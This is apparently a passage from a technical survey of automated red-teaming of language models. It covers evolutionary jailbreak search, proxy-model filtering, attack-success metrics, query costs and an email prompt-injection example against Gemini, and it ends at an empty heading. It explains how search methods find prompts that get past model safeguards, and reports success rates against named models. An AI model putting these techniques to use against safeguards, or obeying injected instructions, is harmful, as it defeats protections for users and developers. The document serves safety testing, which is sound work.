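# Evolutionary Generation of Jailbreak Attacks and the Reliability of Proxy-Model Filtering in Automated Red-Teaming

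## Jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and the cost of testing

Automated red-teaming uses software to search for inputs that make a model behave unsafely, so that people can measure the faults and fix them. For large language models, these inputs are mostly written prompts. A common search method is evolutionary search, in which the software keeps a population of prompts and makes new ones by combining existing prompts (crossover) or changing part of one (mutation). It breeds from the prompts with the highest score, or fitness. Such a search can easily write thousands of prompts, but testing them is harder because each trial on the target model costs money, takes time or uses up part of a limited access allowance. Some testers therefore try the prompts on a cheaper model first and run only those that do well there on the target model.

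The target model is the model under test. The proxy model, which many papers call a surrogate, is a cheaper model that usually runs on the tester's own machines. A candidate is a prompt that the search has produced but nobody has yet confirmed on the target. A proxy-model filter is the step that determines, from a candidate's result on the proxy, whether the candidate goes to the target. Filtering can greatly reduce the cost of testing, but it makes the test of one model depend on the behaviour of another. The central question is therefore what a tester can conclude about the target from candidates that a different model selected.

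### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead defines a jailbreak by intention, as a prompt from the model's own user that aims to get round restrictions on the output. That definition includes failed attempts. The narrower sense is more useful here because testers need to count successes.

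Vassilev and colleagues use "red-teaming" for any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) treat jailbreaking as the part of red-teaming that tries to get harmful responses past a model's safeguards. Their system, *AGENTICRED*, evolves whole attack procedures.

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which an instruction is hidden in data that the model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who regularly asks Google's Gemini to summarise unread email. An attacker sends that user a message containing an instruction to forward the user's private mail. The attack succeeds if Gemini follows the instruction instead of just summarising the message. The user did nothing wrong, and developers don't train models to refuse to forward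 email. Even a model that never produced forbidden content could follow such an instruction, as Shi and colleagues point out, so a good score on jailbreak tests does not show that a model resists injection.

Success is also harder to check for a jailbreak than in the Gemini tests, where a program could check whether the output contained the function call that sends the private data, in the right format. Jailbreaks rarely produce such a clear sign, so a person or a model usually has to read the response and decide whether it amounts to harmful help.

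Researchers differ on how to separate jailbreaks from prompt injection. Shi and colleagues class jailbreaks as a kind of *direct* prompt injection, with the user as the attacker. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by what the attack subverts, which is the goals an application's builder wrote into the prompt for prompt injection and the content policy of the model's maker for jailbreaks. They add that their search method could look for either kind of attack.

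### Counting successes

The judge is the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines jailbreaking as finding a prompt *P* such that JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) = True, where *G* is a harmful goal and LLM(*P*) is the target model's response. Because the judge is part of this definition, some prompts that count as jailbreaks under one judge don't count under a stricter one, even though the target model hasn't changed.

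Testers usually summarize results with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of either attempts or harmful goals that the judge counts as successful. These two rates can differ widely. If a tester makes twenty attempts at each of ten goals, and succeeds exactly once on six of them and never on the other four, the ASR is 60% by goal but 3% by attempt.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, count by goal and fix the number of calls to the target, *B*, that an attack may spend on each one. With *J* for the judge, their definition is

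$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le b\le B} J\big(x_i,\,T(p_{i,b})\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of *n* harmful goals, $p_{i,b}$ is the prompt the attack sends on its *b*-th call for that goal, and *T* is the target. *J* returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the maximum counts a goal as a success if any of its calls succeeds.

The choice of call budget *B* can decide which attack looks better, so two attacks can't be ranked by ASRs whose budgets differ or are missing. He et al. compared several attacks, including Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a 2024 method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts for another, and Best-of-N, which repeatedly samples random variations of a prompt. On the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 200 harmful goals, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of goals within five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N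 succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

Note what *B* leaves out. It counts calls to the target, so a trial on a proxy model is free by this measure.

### What a trial on the target costs

In Chao and colleagues' 2024 comparison, PAIR, another method in which a model rewrites prompts, averaged between 30 and 88 queries, depending on the target. GCG, which uses the target's gradients to edit a string of text, took 256,000. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, that many queries to GPT-3.5-Turbo cost $18 at the time.

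Evolutionary search falls between the two. When He and colleagues re-ran AutoDAN, an early evolutionary attack, with a limit of 100 calls per goal, it used about 80 per goal on average across five targets. For 200 goals, that is about 16,000 calls per target. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), a paper on prompt injection against AI agents, estimates that 10,000 training queries to a model such as GPT-5 can cost more than $100.

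These sums are manageable for a laboratory, but they multiply when testers repeat a run for every model version and setting. Calls to the target model account for only part of the spending. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a red-teaming system that evolves attack strategies, two runs cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours. Judging accounted for 54–72% of the spending because three judges processed every prompt and response in full. A filter that reduces target calls doesn't lower judging costs unless it also reduces the amount of judging.

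Access is often the tighter limit. He and colleagues note that commercial providers impose quotas and rate limits, and that repeated adversarial queries can trigger abuse detection, warnings or account suspension. For this reason, they object to combining all of an attack's computation into one figure. An hour of computation on the tester's own machine may involve as much arithmetic as an hour on the target, but only querying the target can get the tester locked out.

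Testing time can also be short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators who have to wait for the public release may be unable to collect enough data for a statistically significant result because of rate limits.

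A proxy-model filter is one of several ways to work with a limited number of calls to the target model. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) presents a way to choose which attack to try next from a fixed library of known attacks, which suits a tester who wants to re-check old faults. A tester who evolves new prompts has no such library and needs a way to sort candidates that have never been tried on any model.

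### What the tester can see

How much a single trial teaches depends on what comes back from it. There are three main cases.

With full access to the weights (white-box access), a tester can run the model, read its internal activations and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. A search can use the gradients to estimate which edits are promising before trying any.

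In a common form of grey-box access, the tester sees only output scores along with the response. These scores are the probabilities that the model gave to some of the possible next tokens, the word-pieces in which it writes. Interfaces usually return them as logarithms, or log-probabilities. A search can use them to rank candidates that failed. Suppose the target refuses two candidates, but it gave a compliant opening a probability of one in fifty in response to the first and one in fifty thousand in response to the second. The scores show that the first is the better parent.

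With black-box access, the tester sees only the text of the responses, so both candidates look the same because the target refuses both. Evolutionary search needs no gradients, which is why Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, consider it well suited to models that reveal little. But it does need candidates to differ in fitness. If the target refuses the whole first generation in much the same words, every candidate ties and the search can only choose parents at random. A judge that grades responses on a scale can recover some differences in fitness if the responses themselves differ.

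Outside testers usually see only the text a model produces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Most model endpoints don't return log-probability scores either. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a request to every model endpoint on OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one interface. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, and their providers returned at most 20 per token. Among the leading commercial models, Google's Gemini offered log-probabilities at version 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from 3.0 Pro onward, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

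Providers can have security reasons for this. Vassilev and colleagues list limits on returned probabilities and on the total number of queries among the measures that make attacks harder. An honest tester with an ordinary account faces the same limits as an attacker.

A tester who runs a proxy model locally can get the gradients and scores that the target's interface withholds, and can repeat trials without a provider counting the queries. But these results describe the proxy and may not hold for the target. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledged that their attack's success would depend on how closely scores on the proxy approximated scores on the target. This is a question of transfer, which is when an attack found on one model succeeds on another. A tester with the target's full weights has less need to take this risk, though a small proxy may still be useful if the target is very large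 and slow to run.

### From candidate to reported result

In its simplest form a filtered test runs in six steps. The numbers here are invented.

1. The search generates 1,000 candidates.
2. The tester runs all 1,000 on the proxy model and records a result for each, either a judge's verdict on the response or a score computed from the proxy's output probabilities.
3. The filter keeps the best 50 and discards 950.
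4. The tester sends those 50 to the target, once each, and collects the responses.
5. The judge reads the responses and marks 20 as successful attacks.
6. The tester reports the ASR, and passes the successful prompts to the people who can repair the fault.

An evolutionary search then repeats the loop, using results from the proxy, the target or both as fitness for the next generation.

PAL, the 2024 attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, is an early and clear example of the middle steps. It uses the proxy's gradients to propose changes instead of breeding prompts, but it filters candidates in the same way. In each round it produces 128 candidates, ranks them by how probable they make a compliant answer on the proxy, and sends the top 32 to the target, so three quarters of the candidates need no target call. The next round builds on whichever of the 32 scores best on the target.

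Two similar designs differ from this one. TAP, devised by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, also discards unpromising prompts before they reach the target, but it assesses the prompt itself and does not need a proxy to answer it. Yuan and colleagues ran their whole evolutionary search against models on their own machines, partly for stable and reliable access, and then tried the resulting attack systems on commercial models. Their method had no filter to decide which individual candidates to test on the target.

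The pipeline may need to judge the proxy's responses as well as the target's, which reduces the savings from filtering. In the example, judging all 1,000 proxy responses brings the total to 1,050 judgements, compared with 1,000 in an unfiltered test. The filter therefore avoids 950 target calls but adds 50 judgements. If judging is the larger expense, as it was in *AutoRISE*, the filter could be a poor way to save money but still useful where access to the target is limited. A filter like PAL's avoids the extra judgements because it uses the proxy's probabilities.

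A filtered test uses a proxy model to predict how the target would respond, and a judge in place of a human to decide whether a response is harmful. Both are often language models, sometimes of the same family, so "the model's score" could refer to either.

Errors by the judge and the proxy filter need different remedies. The judge that Yuan and colleagues used agreed with the majority of human raters on 88.5% of responses, yet it counted as successes a quarter of those the raters had called failures. This distorts the results, but a tester can find and correct the errors because the responses are saved, and people or a better judge can reread them. The target never responded to the candidates that the proxy filtered out, so even a perfect judge would have nothing to assess.

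In the invented example, the tester could report an ASR of 40%, based on the 50 attempts on the target, or 2%, based on all 1,000 candidates. Neither figure measures how often the candidates would have succeeded against the target without the filter. If the judge was right, the 20 successes are jailbreaks of the target, even though the proxy selected them. The tester knows only how the other 950 candidates performed on the proxy, so anywhere from 20 to 970 of the original 1,000 could have worked on the target. To narrow that range, the tester has to know how closely success on this proxy correlates with success on this target.

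## How crossover and mutation produce attack prompts

The 1,000 candidates in that example would not be independent, because each generation descends from the best of the previous one. Later candidates share wording and structure with earlier ones, and an error in one prompt's score carries over to its descendants. The prompts that reach a proxy-model filter therefore depend on how the search breeds them.

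### One generation, step by step

Most of the methods below are versions of this loop:

```
population = N starting prompts
score every prompt
repeat:
    elites = the few best prompts
    children = []
    until elites and children together number N:
        pick two parents, favouring high scores
        child = crossover(parents), or a copy of one parent
        child = mutate(child)
        add child to children
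    score the children
    population = elites + children
until a prompt succeeds or the budget runs out
```

The starting population may draw on no knowledge of past attacks or a great deal. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, began with random strings of tokens. According to Dong and colleagues, AutoDAN begins with prototype jailbreak prompts. With a start like that, some attacks succeed before any crossover or mutation. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, evolved attacks on models that reason before they answer, and recorded how many calls each of five harmful goals took. One goal took ten calls, just enough to test the ten prompts in the starting population.

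Each prompt then needs a fitness score, and the calls to the model are made to compute it. Lapid and colleagues wanted a single suffix, a string added to the end of a request, that would work on many different requests. They scored each suffix on a new set of 50 requests every generation. Over 100 generations, this took 50,000 calls with ten suffixes and 150,000 with 30. The extra calls brought no visible improvement on Vicuna-7b, an open model from 2023. The best suffix worked on about 95% of test requests with either population size, by the researchers' own rule for success.

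Next, the software picks parents. In tournament selection, it draws a few prompts at random and keeps the fittest. Lapid and colleagues draw two, and Li and colleagues draw three. Under fitness-proportionate selection, a prompt with twice the score has twice the chance of becoming a parent. Fitness-proportionate selection works poorly when scores are close together. If nine prompts score 0.15 and one scores 0.20, the leader has a 13% chance at each draw, barely above the 10% it would have under random selection. A tournament of two gives it a 20% chance, however small its lead.

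Crossover and mutation produce the children, but the best few prompts pass to the next generation unchanged. This rule, known as elitism, ensures that the best score can't fall, provided that scores are repeatable. Language models usually sample their words at random, so a prompt can get a top score by luck and keep its place for the rest of the run. Li and colleagues guard against this by rerunning top-scoring prompts with the randomness turned off.

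Stopping rules differ a lot. Lapid and colleagues always ran 100 generations. Sun and Karafili, in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, stop at the first response that isn't a refusal, or after eight generations. They chose eight after following one difficult goal for 64 generations and seeing long plateaus and increasingly rare improvements. Under this rule, the search ends early against weak targets but runs all eight generations against strong ones. One of their runs took about an hour of processor time against Vicuna, and 59 hours against Llama-2-7b-chat with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text.

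### A harmless example

A toy example is a model that answers questions about library opening hours only if the request has four features: a greeting, the branch name, the day and the word "please". Each feature is marked 1 if present and 0 if missing, and a request's fitness is the number of 1s.

The first parent is "Good morning. When does the Elm Street branch open?", which has the greeting and the branch, so its code is 1100. The second is "Please tell me the opening time for Saturday", or 0011. Both score 2, and the toy model answers neither. Cut both codes in the middle and swap the second halves:

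- 11 + 11 = 1111, which scores 4 and gets an answer
- 00 + 00 = 0000, which scores 0

Survival of the best then keeps the first child and drops the second. Only one of the three possible cuts produces a complete request. A cut after the first feature gives 1011 and 0100, and a cut after the third gives 1101 and 0010.

Mutation alone could also turn 1100 into 1111, but it would have to switch on both missing features and leave the other two unchanged. If each feature flips with probability 0.25, the chance of this is 0.25² × 0.75², or about 3.5%, compared with 33% for crossover with a random cut. This is the classic case for crossover, because each parent contains a different half of the solution and a single step can combine them.

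Crossover only rearranges what the parents already have. Each pair of children above has four 1s in total, as the parents did. If the parents are 1100 and 0110, neither contains "please", so no cut can produce a child that does. The best possible child is 1110, and if no other prompt in the population contains "please", the search cannot get past 1110 until a mutation adds the word. At the same mutation rate of 0.25, a mutated copy of 1110 becomes 1111 about 10.5% of the time.

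At that rate, mutation also damages good prompts. A copy of the finished 1111 stays unchanged only 32% of the time. Lower rates preserve good prompts more often but find new features more slowly. Elitism reduces this trade-off by keeping one unchanged copy of the best prompt while the others mutate.

Two assumptions make the toy example easier than the real problem. First, its fitness function gives partial credit, whereas a target that refuses every candidate in the same words gives none. Second, its features are independent of each other. They would not be if the library's model answered only requests written in a single language. A French parent and an English parent might then each be nearly right, yet every child that mixed the two languages would fail. Crossover helps when parts that work in one prompt still work when combined with parts of another, and whether this is true of jailbreak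 prompts has to be tested by experiment.

### What the operators change

In the toy example, a candidate is a row of four bits. A real method needs a definition of what counts as a part of a prompt, and that definition determines both the size of the search and what the resulting prompts look like.

Lapid and colleagues worked with single tokens. Their crossover cuts two strings at the same random point and swaps the ends, and their mutation replaces randomly chosen tokens with others from the vocabulary. Llama 2 and Vicuna have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so even the shortest suffixes they tried, 20 tokens long, allow about 10⁹⁰ possibilities. The suffixes they found mix word fragments from several scripts in ways no person would write, and the researchers point out that a filter for improbable text might catch them. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) also evolves a suffix for use with many requests,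 but it describes using a language model to write meaningful suffixes.

AutoDAN, published in the same year as Open Sesame, varies readable text at two levels. As Sun and Karafili describe it, selection and crossover work on paragraphs, and a language model rephrases some of the children. A second stage works within sentences and keeps a running score for individual words, so words from successful prompts tend to reappear. BlackDAN (2024) also evolves readable prompts but judges them by two scores at once.

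Most of the variety in AutoDAN's prompts appears to come from crossover. *CRaFT* (2026), which uses AutoDAN as a baseline, lists the default settings of a widely used implementation as 16 prompts, 100 steps, a crossover rate of 0.5 and a mutation rate of 0.01. If the mutation rate is the chance that a child is rewritten, a full run rewrites about 15 of its roughly 1,500 children.

GPTFuzzer (2023) works with a larger unit, the whole template, which is a text with an empty slot for the request. A language model rewrites the template, and one successful template can serve many goals. GeneShift (2025) evolves lists of rewriting rules instead of the finished text. A harmless list might be "make it formal, then turn it into a letter". Crossover can swap rules between two lists without cutting through a sentence.

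Li and colleagues use a method close to the toy example. Each candidate is a list of nine attributes with at most 50 options for each, and a fixed procedure turns the list into text. Crossover swaps attributes between parents, and mutation replaces one option with another. There are at most 50⁹ combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, far fewer than 10⁹⁰. They built the options from the output of an earlier attack, so the search begins in a region where attacks already worked and can leave it only by combining the options in new ways. The exact list of attributes seems to matter only moderately. Removing any one attribute lowered success against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% of goals to between 80% and 98%.

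### Language models as operators

Crossover and mutation operators that ignore meaning can produce broken sentences. Splicing halves of the two library requests might produce the child "Good morning. When does opening time for Saturday". A language model given both parents and an instruction to combine them could write "Good morning. Please tell me when the Elm Street branch opens on Saturday". The model chooses each word to fit the words before it, which keeps the sentence grammatical without separate grammar rules and, to some extent, keeps related parts of a prompt together.

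*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoJail, a system in which each candidate includes a pair of small programs, one to disguise a request and one to restore it. Changing random characters in a program nearly always breaks it, so EvoJail uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write a variation on one parent (mutation) or to combine two (crossover). The software then checks that the second program undoes the first and, if it doesn't, sends the pair back for repair, up to ten times.

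EvoJail also labels each parent by whether it did better than, worse than or the same as its own parents. The language model can use these labels to guess which changes helped, whereas blind operators can't learn from results this way. *REPRO* (2026) extends crossover to several parents and uses a language model to merge techniques from different families of attack. Its claim to introduce the first such operator to combine multiple parents is doubtful, since EvoJail's crossover already gives a language model two parents.

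Using a language model to mutate prompts biases the search. Random token replacement is clumsy, but it can in principle reach any string. A language model gives almost all strings a negligible probability and keeps producing common phrasings. It may also refuse to write some candidates, or fail to produce kinds of attack that were rare in its training data. A tester who finds no attacks this way has learned less about unusual prompts than about the prompts the model tends to write.

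Sun and Karafili give this as a reason to avoid helper models, whose abilities and biases can confound the results. They didn't measure the effect or avoid it entirely, since they used ChatGPT-4o to rephrase one of their starting templates and produce more like it. Human designers also introduce bias through the instructions they write. For example, EvoJail's prompts suggest which kinds of structure to try and rule out letter-level encodings.

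Using the same or related models for different steps can make the bias hard to see. Hong and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 both to write candidates and to judge whether they succeeded, so any blind spot in the model could affect both steps. The same concern would apply if a tester's operator and proxy model came from one family. The operator would tend to write prompts in a style familiar to the proxy, which might respond to them quite differently from the target.

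### Breeding for more than one goal

A tester may want prompts that succeed, stay readable and keep to the original request. The simplest way to combine these objectives is a weighted sum of their scores, but the result depends on the weights, and nobody knows the right ones beforehand. Pareto selection compares candidates without weights. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

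EvoJail has two objectives, a high success rate and a low perplexity of the target's response. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, so fluent writing scores low. Take four invented candidates, each tried on ten requests:

| Candidate | Successes | Perplexity of responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 30 |
| B | 7 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 15 |
| D | 0 | 8 |

B beats C on both counts, so C is dominated. A, B and D form the front because, in any pair of them, each is better on one count. At the end of each generation, EvoJail pools parents and children, fills the next population from the front, and uses the next-best layer only if places remain.

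Prompt D stays in the population despite having no successes, because a polite refusal is fluent English and the perplexity objective on its own rewards prompts that the target refuses. EvoJail limits this problem by choosing parents on success alone about half the time and by ranking the final front by success. Even so, prompts like D take up scarce places in a population of only ten.

This problem gets worse as the number of objectives grows. *REPRO* selects on four: attack success, transfer to other environments, how easily a detector notices the prompt, and length. If ten candidates had random, unrelated scores, about three of them would be on the front with two objectives and about seven with four. When most of the population is on the front, selection has little basis for preferring one candidate over another. Real objectives are usually related, so these figures only show the tendency.

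Hong and colleagues compared EvoJail with six other attacks by hypervolume, the share of the possible score space that an attack's results dominate. They tested each of three target models on six sets of ten requests, and EvoJail came first in 15 of the 18 cases. It lost the other three to CodeAttack, a hand-designed attack, all on GPT-4.1 nano, the only commercial model of the three. CodeAttack also won both comparisons on that model for requests not used in the search.

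The methods compared here required very different amounts of search, and CodeAttack needs none. EvoJail ran 20 rounds with ten new candidates each. If every candidate tried every request once, it collected around 2,100 responses per case, including those from the starting population. The comparison shows that EvoJail can find good attacks without a person designing each one, but not how much of the gain came from crossover, mutation or Pareto selection, because Hong and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing each component.

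### Mutation rates that respond to progress

A search that keeps improving should probably leave its good prompts mostly alone, and one that has stalled needs new material. Li and colleagues build this into their mutation rate. With $\mu_k$ for the rate in generation $k$, the rule is

$$\mu_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \max(\mu_k - 0.1,\ 0.1) & \text{if the best score rose} \\ \min(\mu_k + 0.1,\ 0.3) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

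The mutation rate starts at 0.1 and applies to each of the nine attributes separately. At 0.1, a child has an average of 0.9 changed attributes, and 39% of children have none. At 0.3, the average is 2.7, and 4% of children have none.

Two experiments appear to support the rule. With the adaptive rate, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking succeeded on 100% of goals and took 206 seconds on average. A fixed rate of 0.2 reached 90% in 296 seconds, a rate that declined on a set curve did about the same, and a random rate reached 88% in 562 seconds. Against OpenAI's o1-mini, success fell from 90% to 60% of goals when Li and colleagues switched the adaptation off.

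The second result is hard to believe because, in the same experiment, a version that stopped after one generation had an 80% success rate. Adaptation has no effect in a single generation, so this version effectively ran without it too. Running more generations at a fixed rate should then raise success or leave it unchanged, since elitism keeps the best prompt, but it apparently lowered success by 20 points. Either chance plays a large part in these figures or the versions differed in some other way.

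The rate also has very little time to adapt, because the search runs for at most three generations, enough for a couple of adjustments. Li and colleagues write that the rate rises after three generations without progress, which would be too late to matter, but their formula raises it after one. Adapting the rate is a sensible idea with a long history in evolutionary computation, but a three-generation search is a poor test of it.

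### Does crossover earn its place?

The most direct comparison on language models suggests that crossover is not essential, although the toy example makes it look that way. Sun and Karafili compared a genetic algorithm, which uses crossover and mutation, with an evolution strategy, which uses only mutation. Both searches used the same starting templates and fitness function.

They tested the genetic algorithm and the evolution strategy on 574 harmful goals from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and counted a goal as a success if at least one response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Their hardest target was Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, with its system prompt on. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 23.5% of goals against this target, and the evolution strategy on 30.3%. Without the system prompt, the figures were 82.1% and 91.3%. On the easier targets, both methods reached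 99% or more.

With this many goals, a gap of seven points is larger than the choice of goals would usually produce by chance, although Sun and Karafili report no repeated runs of the search itself. The gap still can't settle the value of crossover, because the two searches differed in much else:

| | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Swaps three large blocks of text | None |
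| Mutation, at most | 30% of words | 45% of words |
| Population | 10 | 14 |
| Choice of parents | By lot, weighted by fitness | The two best |
| New prompts added per generation | 10 | 7 |

The difference in population size could explain part of the result. Sun and Karafili state that population size and the number of generations limit the number of calls. Over eight generations, the genetic algorithm can therefore make up to 80 calls per goal and the evolution strategy up to 112, which is 40% more.

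The choice of parents may matter even more. On the difficult goal that Sun and Karafili followed, the genetic algorithm's fitness stayed around 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1. When all scores are low and close together, a weighted lottery barely favours the best prompts, as in the earlier example of 13% against 10%. The evolution strategy, by contrast, always bred from the top two prompts. The genetic algorithm may therefore have lost on the hardest target because it chose parents almost at random, and crossover may have done no harm.

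Its crossover was also limited. Each prompt consisted of an opening text, a template containing the goal, and a closing text, so two parents could be recombined in only a few ways. The opening and closing texts were largely random passages from books and Wikipedia, which left little useful material for a child prompt to inherit. Crossover might be much more effective in a search that merges two partly successful ideas than in one that swaps random passages.

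Neither figure shows how much evolution of any kind contributed. Sun and Karafili's baseline of 0.9% on the hardest target comes from sending the harmful goals without a template. The starting templates must therefore account for some of the rise to 23.5% or 30.3%, but the published success rates don't show how much. For the weaker models, the researchers found that good prompts often appeared in the first generations, which suggests that the templates accounted for much of the success.

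Results for AutoDAN give some support to finer-grained variation. Sun and Karafili ran it in two forms with its language-model rewriting disabled. The plain genetic version succeeded on 37.9% of goals against Llama 2, and the version that also works on sentences and words on 61.3%. On Vicuna both were at about 99%. Crossover of paragraphs was present in both forms, so the difference speaks for the second level of changes and leaves crossover untested. (A comparison with Sun and Karafili's own methods is less safe. They describe a different set of goals for this experiment, yet their own two success rates on Llama 2 are identical to those from the first.)

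A search can do well with no crossover whatever. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FORGEDAN*, used eleven kinds of mutation, from changed letters to reordered clauses, and a population of ten for at most five generations. On 520 AdvBench goals they succeeded on 55% to 98%, depending on the target. They then simplified one component at a time:

- With only one kind of mutation, swapping words for synonyms, success stayed between 56% and 98%. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, it even rose slightly.
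- With AutoDAN's fitness measure in place of their own, which compares the meaning of a response with that of a harmful reference answer, success on Gemma-2-9B fell from 98% to 6%.
- With a keyword check as the judge, success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 88% to 2%.

Ten of the eleven mutations therefore added almost nothing to the success rate, which depended almost entirely on the choice of score. Cheng and colleagues argue that the full set still helps with diversity and stability, which a success rate doesn't measure.

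Their loop suggests why the score had so much influence. According to their pseudocode, the judge evaluates only the prompt with the highest fitness in each generation, and new children come from the prompts outside the elite. Fitness therefore guides breeding less than its name implies, and mainly determines which response the judge evaluates. A poor score could leave a successful prompt unnoticed in the population, the same kind of loss that a poor proxy-model filter causes.

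None of these studies isolates the effect of crossover. Dong and colleagues make a similar point about evolutionary attacks in general. Studies often change the representation, the fitness measure, the feedback and the budget together, which makes it hard to tell what evolution itself adds. A fair test would keep everything else in the loop fixed, including the number of calls, and run it many times with crossover on and off. It should also include a third version in which one parent is a random prompt from outside the population. If those children do as well as the ones from ordinary crossover, crossover has only been acting as a large mutation, and choosing a successful second parent added nothing.

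Until someone runs that test, a tester has better reason to work on the starting prompts and the fitness score than on elaborate operators. The evidence for the score is stronger than the evidence for the starting prompts, though it comes from a single system. In a filtered search, the proxy model may supply that score.

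## Keeping attacks varied and evolving whole attack procedures

If the software breeds only from the highest-scoring prompts, the population gradually fills with variants of one successful attack, even if that attack has only a small advantage. Suppose a population contains two families of prompts in equal numbers, one of which succeeds on 60% of attempts and the other on 50%. Under fitness-proportionate selection, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. The better family makes up 86% of the population after ten generations and 97% after twenty. In a population of only ten prompts, the other family has probably died out by then, even though it worked half the time.

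Families of prompts also disappear by chance. If ten prompts have equal scores and the software draws ten parents at random with replacement, each prompt has a 35% chance of leaving no offspring.

### How a search loses variety

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) evolves prompts that make models write abusive text. Early versions kept a population of fixed size, which quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses. Shelar and Desell replaced the fixed size with a threshold that counts any prompt scoring at least 70% of the current best as elite, so near-copies of the leading prompt can't take up all the elite places.

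The most detailed measurements of attack variety come from attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. When only success is rewarded, this training creates a pressure similar to that in evolution. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured variety with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. In three training runs, the average distance between attacks on the same goal fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting value, while the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

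A follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), includes a run with a fixed target, as in an ordinary safety test. The most common four-word opening appeared in 26% of attacks in the first round and 80–92% in the last four of 24 rounds. Late in the run, attacks with that opening succeeded 60% of the time and the others 47%, so training had crowded out attacks that still often worked. This was the only run with a fixed target, but the two runs that also trained the target ended with a dominant opening too.

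This loss of variety weakens a safety test even when the ASR is high. Suppose a target has five weaknesses, and a search finds 50 successful prompts that all exploit the same one. When the developers fix it and rerun the prompts, the ASR drops from 100% to zero, even though the other four weaknesses remain. Counting successes by goal doesn't solve the problem, because one template may work for every goal. The prompts are also less useful as training data, since they teach the model to refuse only one kind of attack.

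### Keeping the best prompt in each cell

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, made variety an explicit aim of the search. They used quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation that looks for many good solutions that differ from one another. Each prompt $x$ has a fitness $f(x)$ and a descriptor $d(x)$, which lists its features. For every combination of features $z$, the search looks for

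$$x_z = \arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x)$$

The software stores these prompts in an archive, a grid with one cell for each combination. An archive of requests to the toy library model might have a row for each language and a column for each level of politeness. A formal French request that works three times in ten would keep its cell even if a casual English one worked nine times in ten, because the two are in different cells and don't compete.

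Rainbow Teaming's archive has ten risk categories and ten attack styles, and so 100 cells. It builds on MAP-Elites, a general quality-diversity method from 2015, and repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a random prompt from the archive and a different cell to fill, favouring cells with low scores.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, changing one feature at a time.
3. The software drops the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's.
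4. The target responds to the new prompt.
5. A judge compares this response with the response to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt with the more harmful response takes the cell.

The judge compares responses instead of scoring them because a score with a fixed maximum can't show any improvement once a prompt reaches it.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 judged the final results. Because the archive holds one prompt per cell, this ASR also measures breadth, provided the cells are labeled correctly. The software assigns a cell before the language model rewrites the prompt and doesn't check that the rewritten prompt belongs there. If the model didn't follow the requested style, several cells could contain the same attack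 under different names. A second judge, Llama Guard, checked whether each response fell into its assigned risk category, but nothing similar checked attack style.

The archive also helps the search. Samvelyan and colleagues tried a version that ignored archived prompts and another that changed prompts only within their own cells. Both did worse than the full method. Apparently, a prompt that works in one category can help the search find one that works in another.

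### A map of 36 combinations

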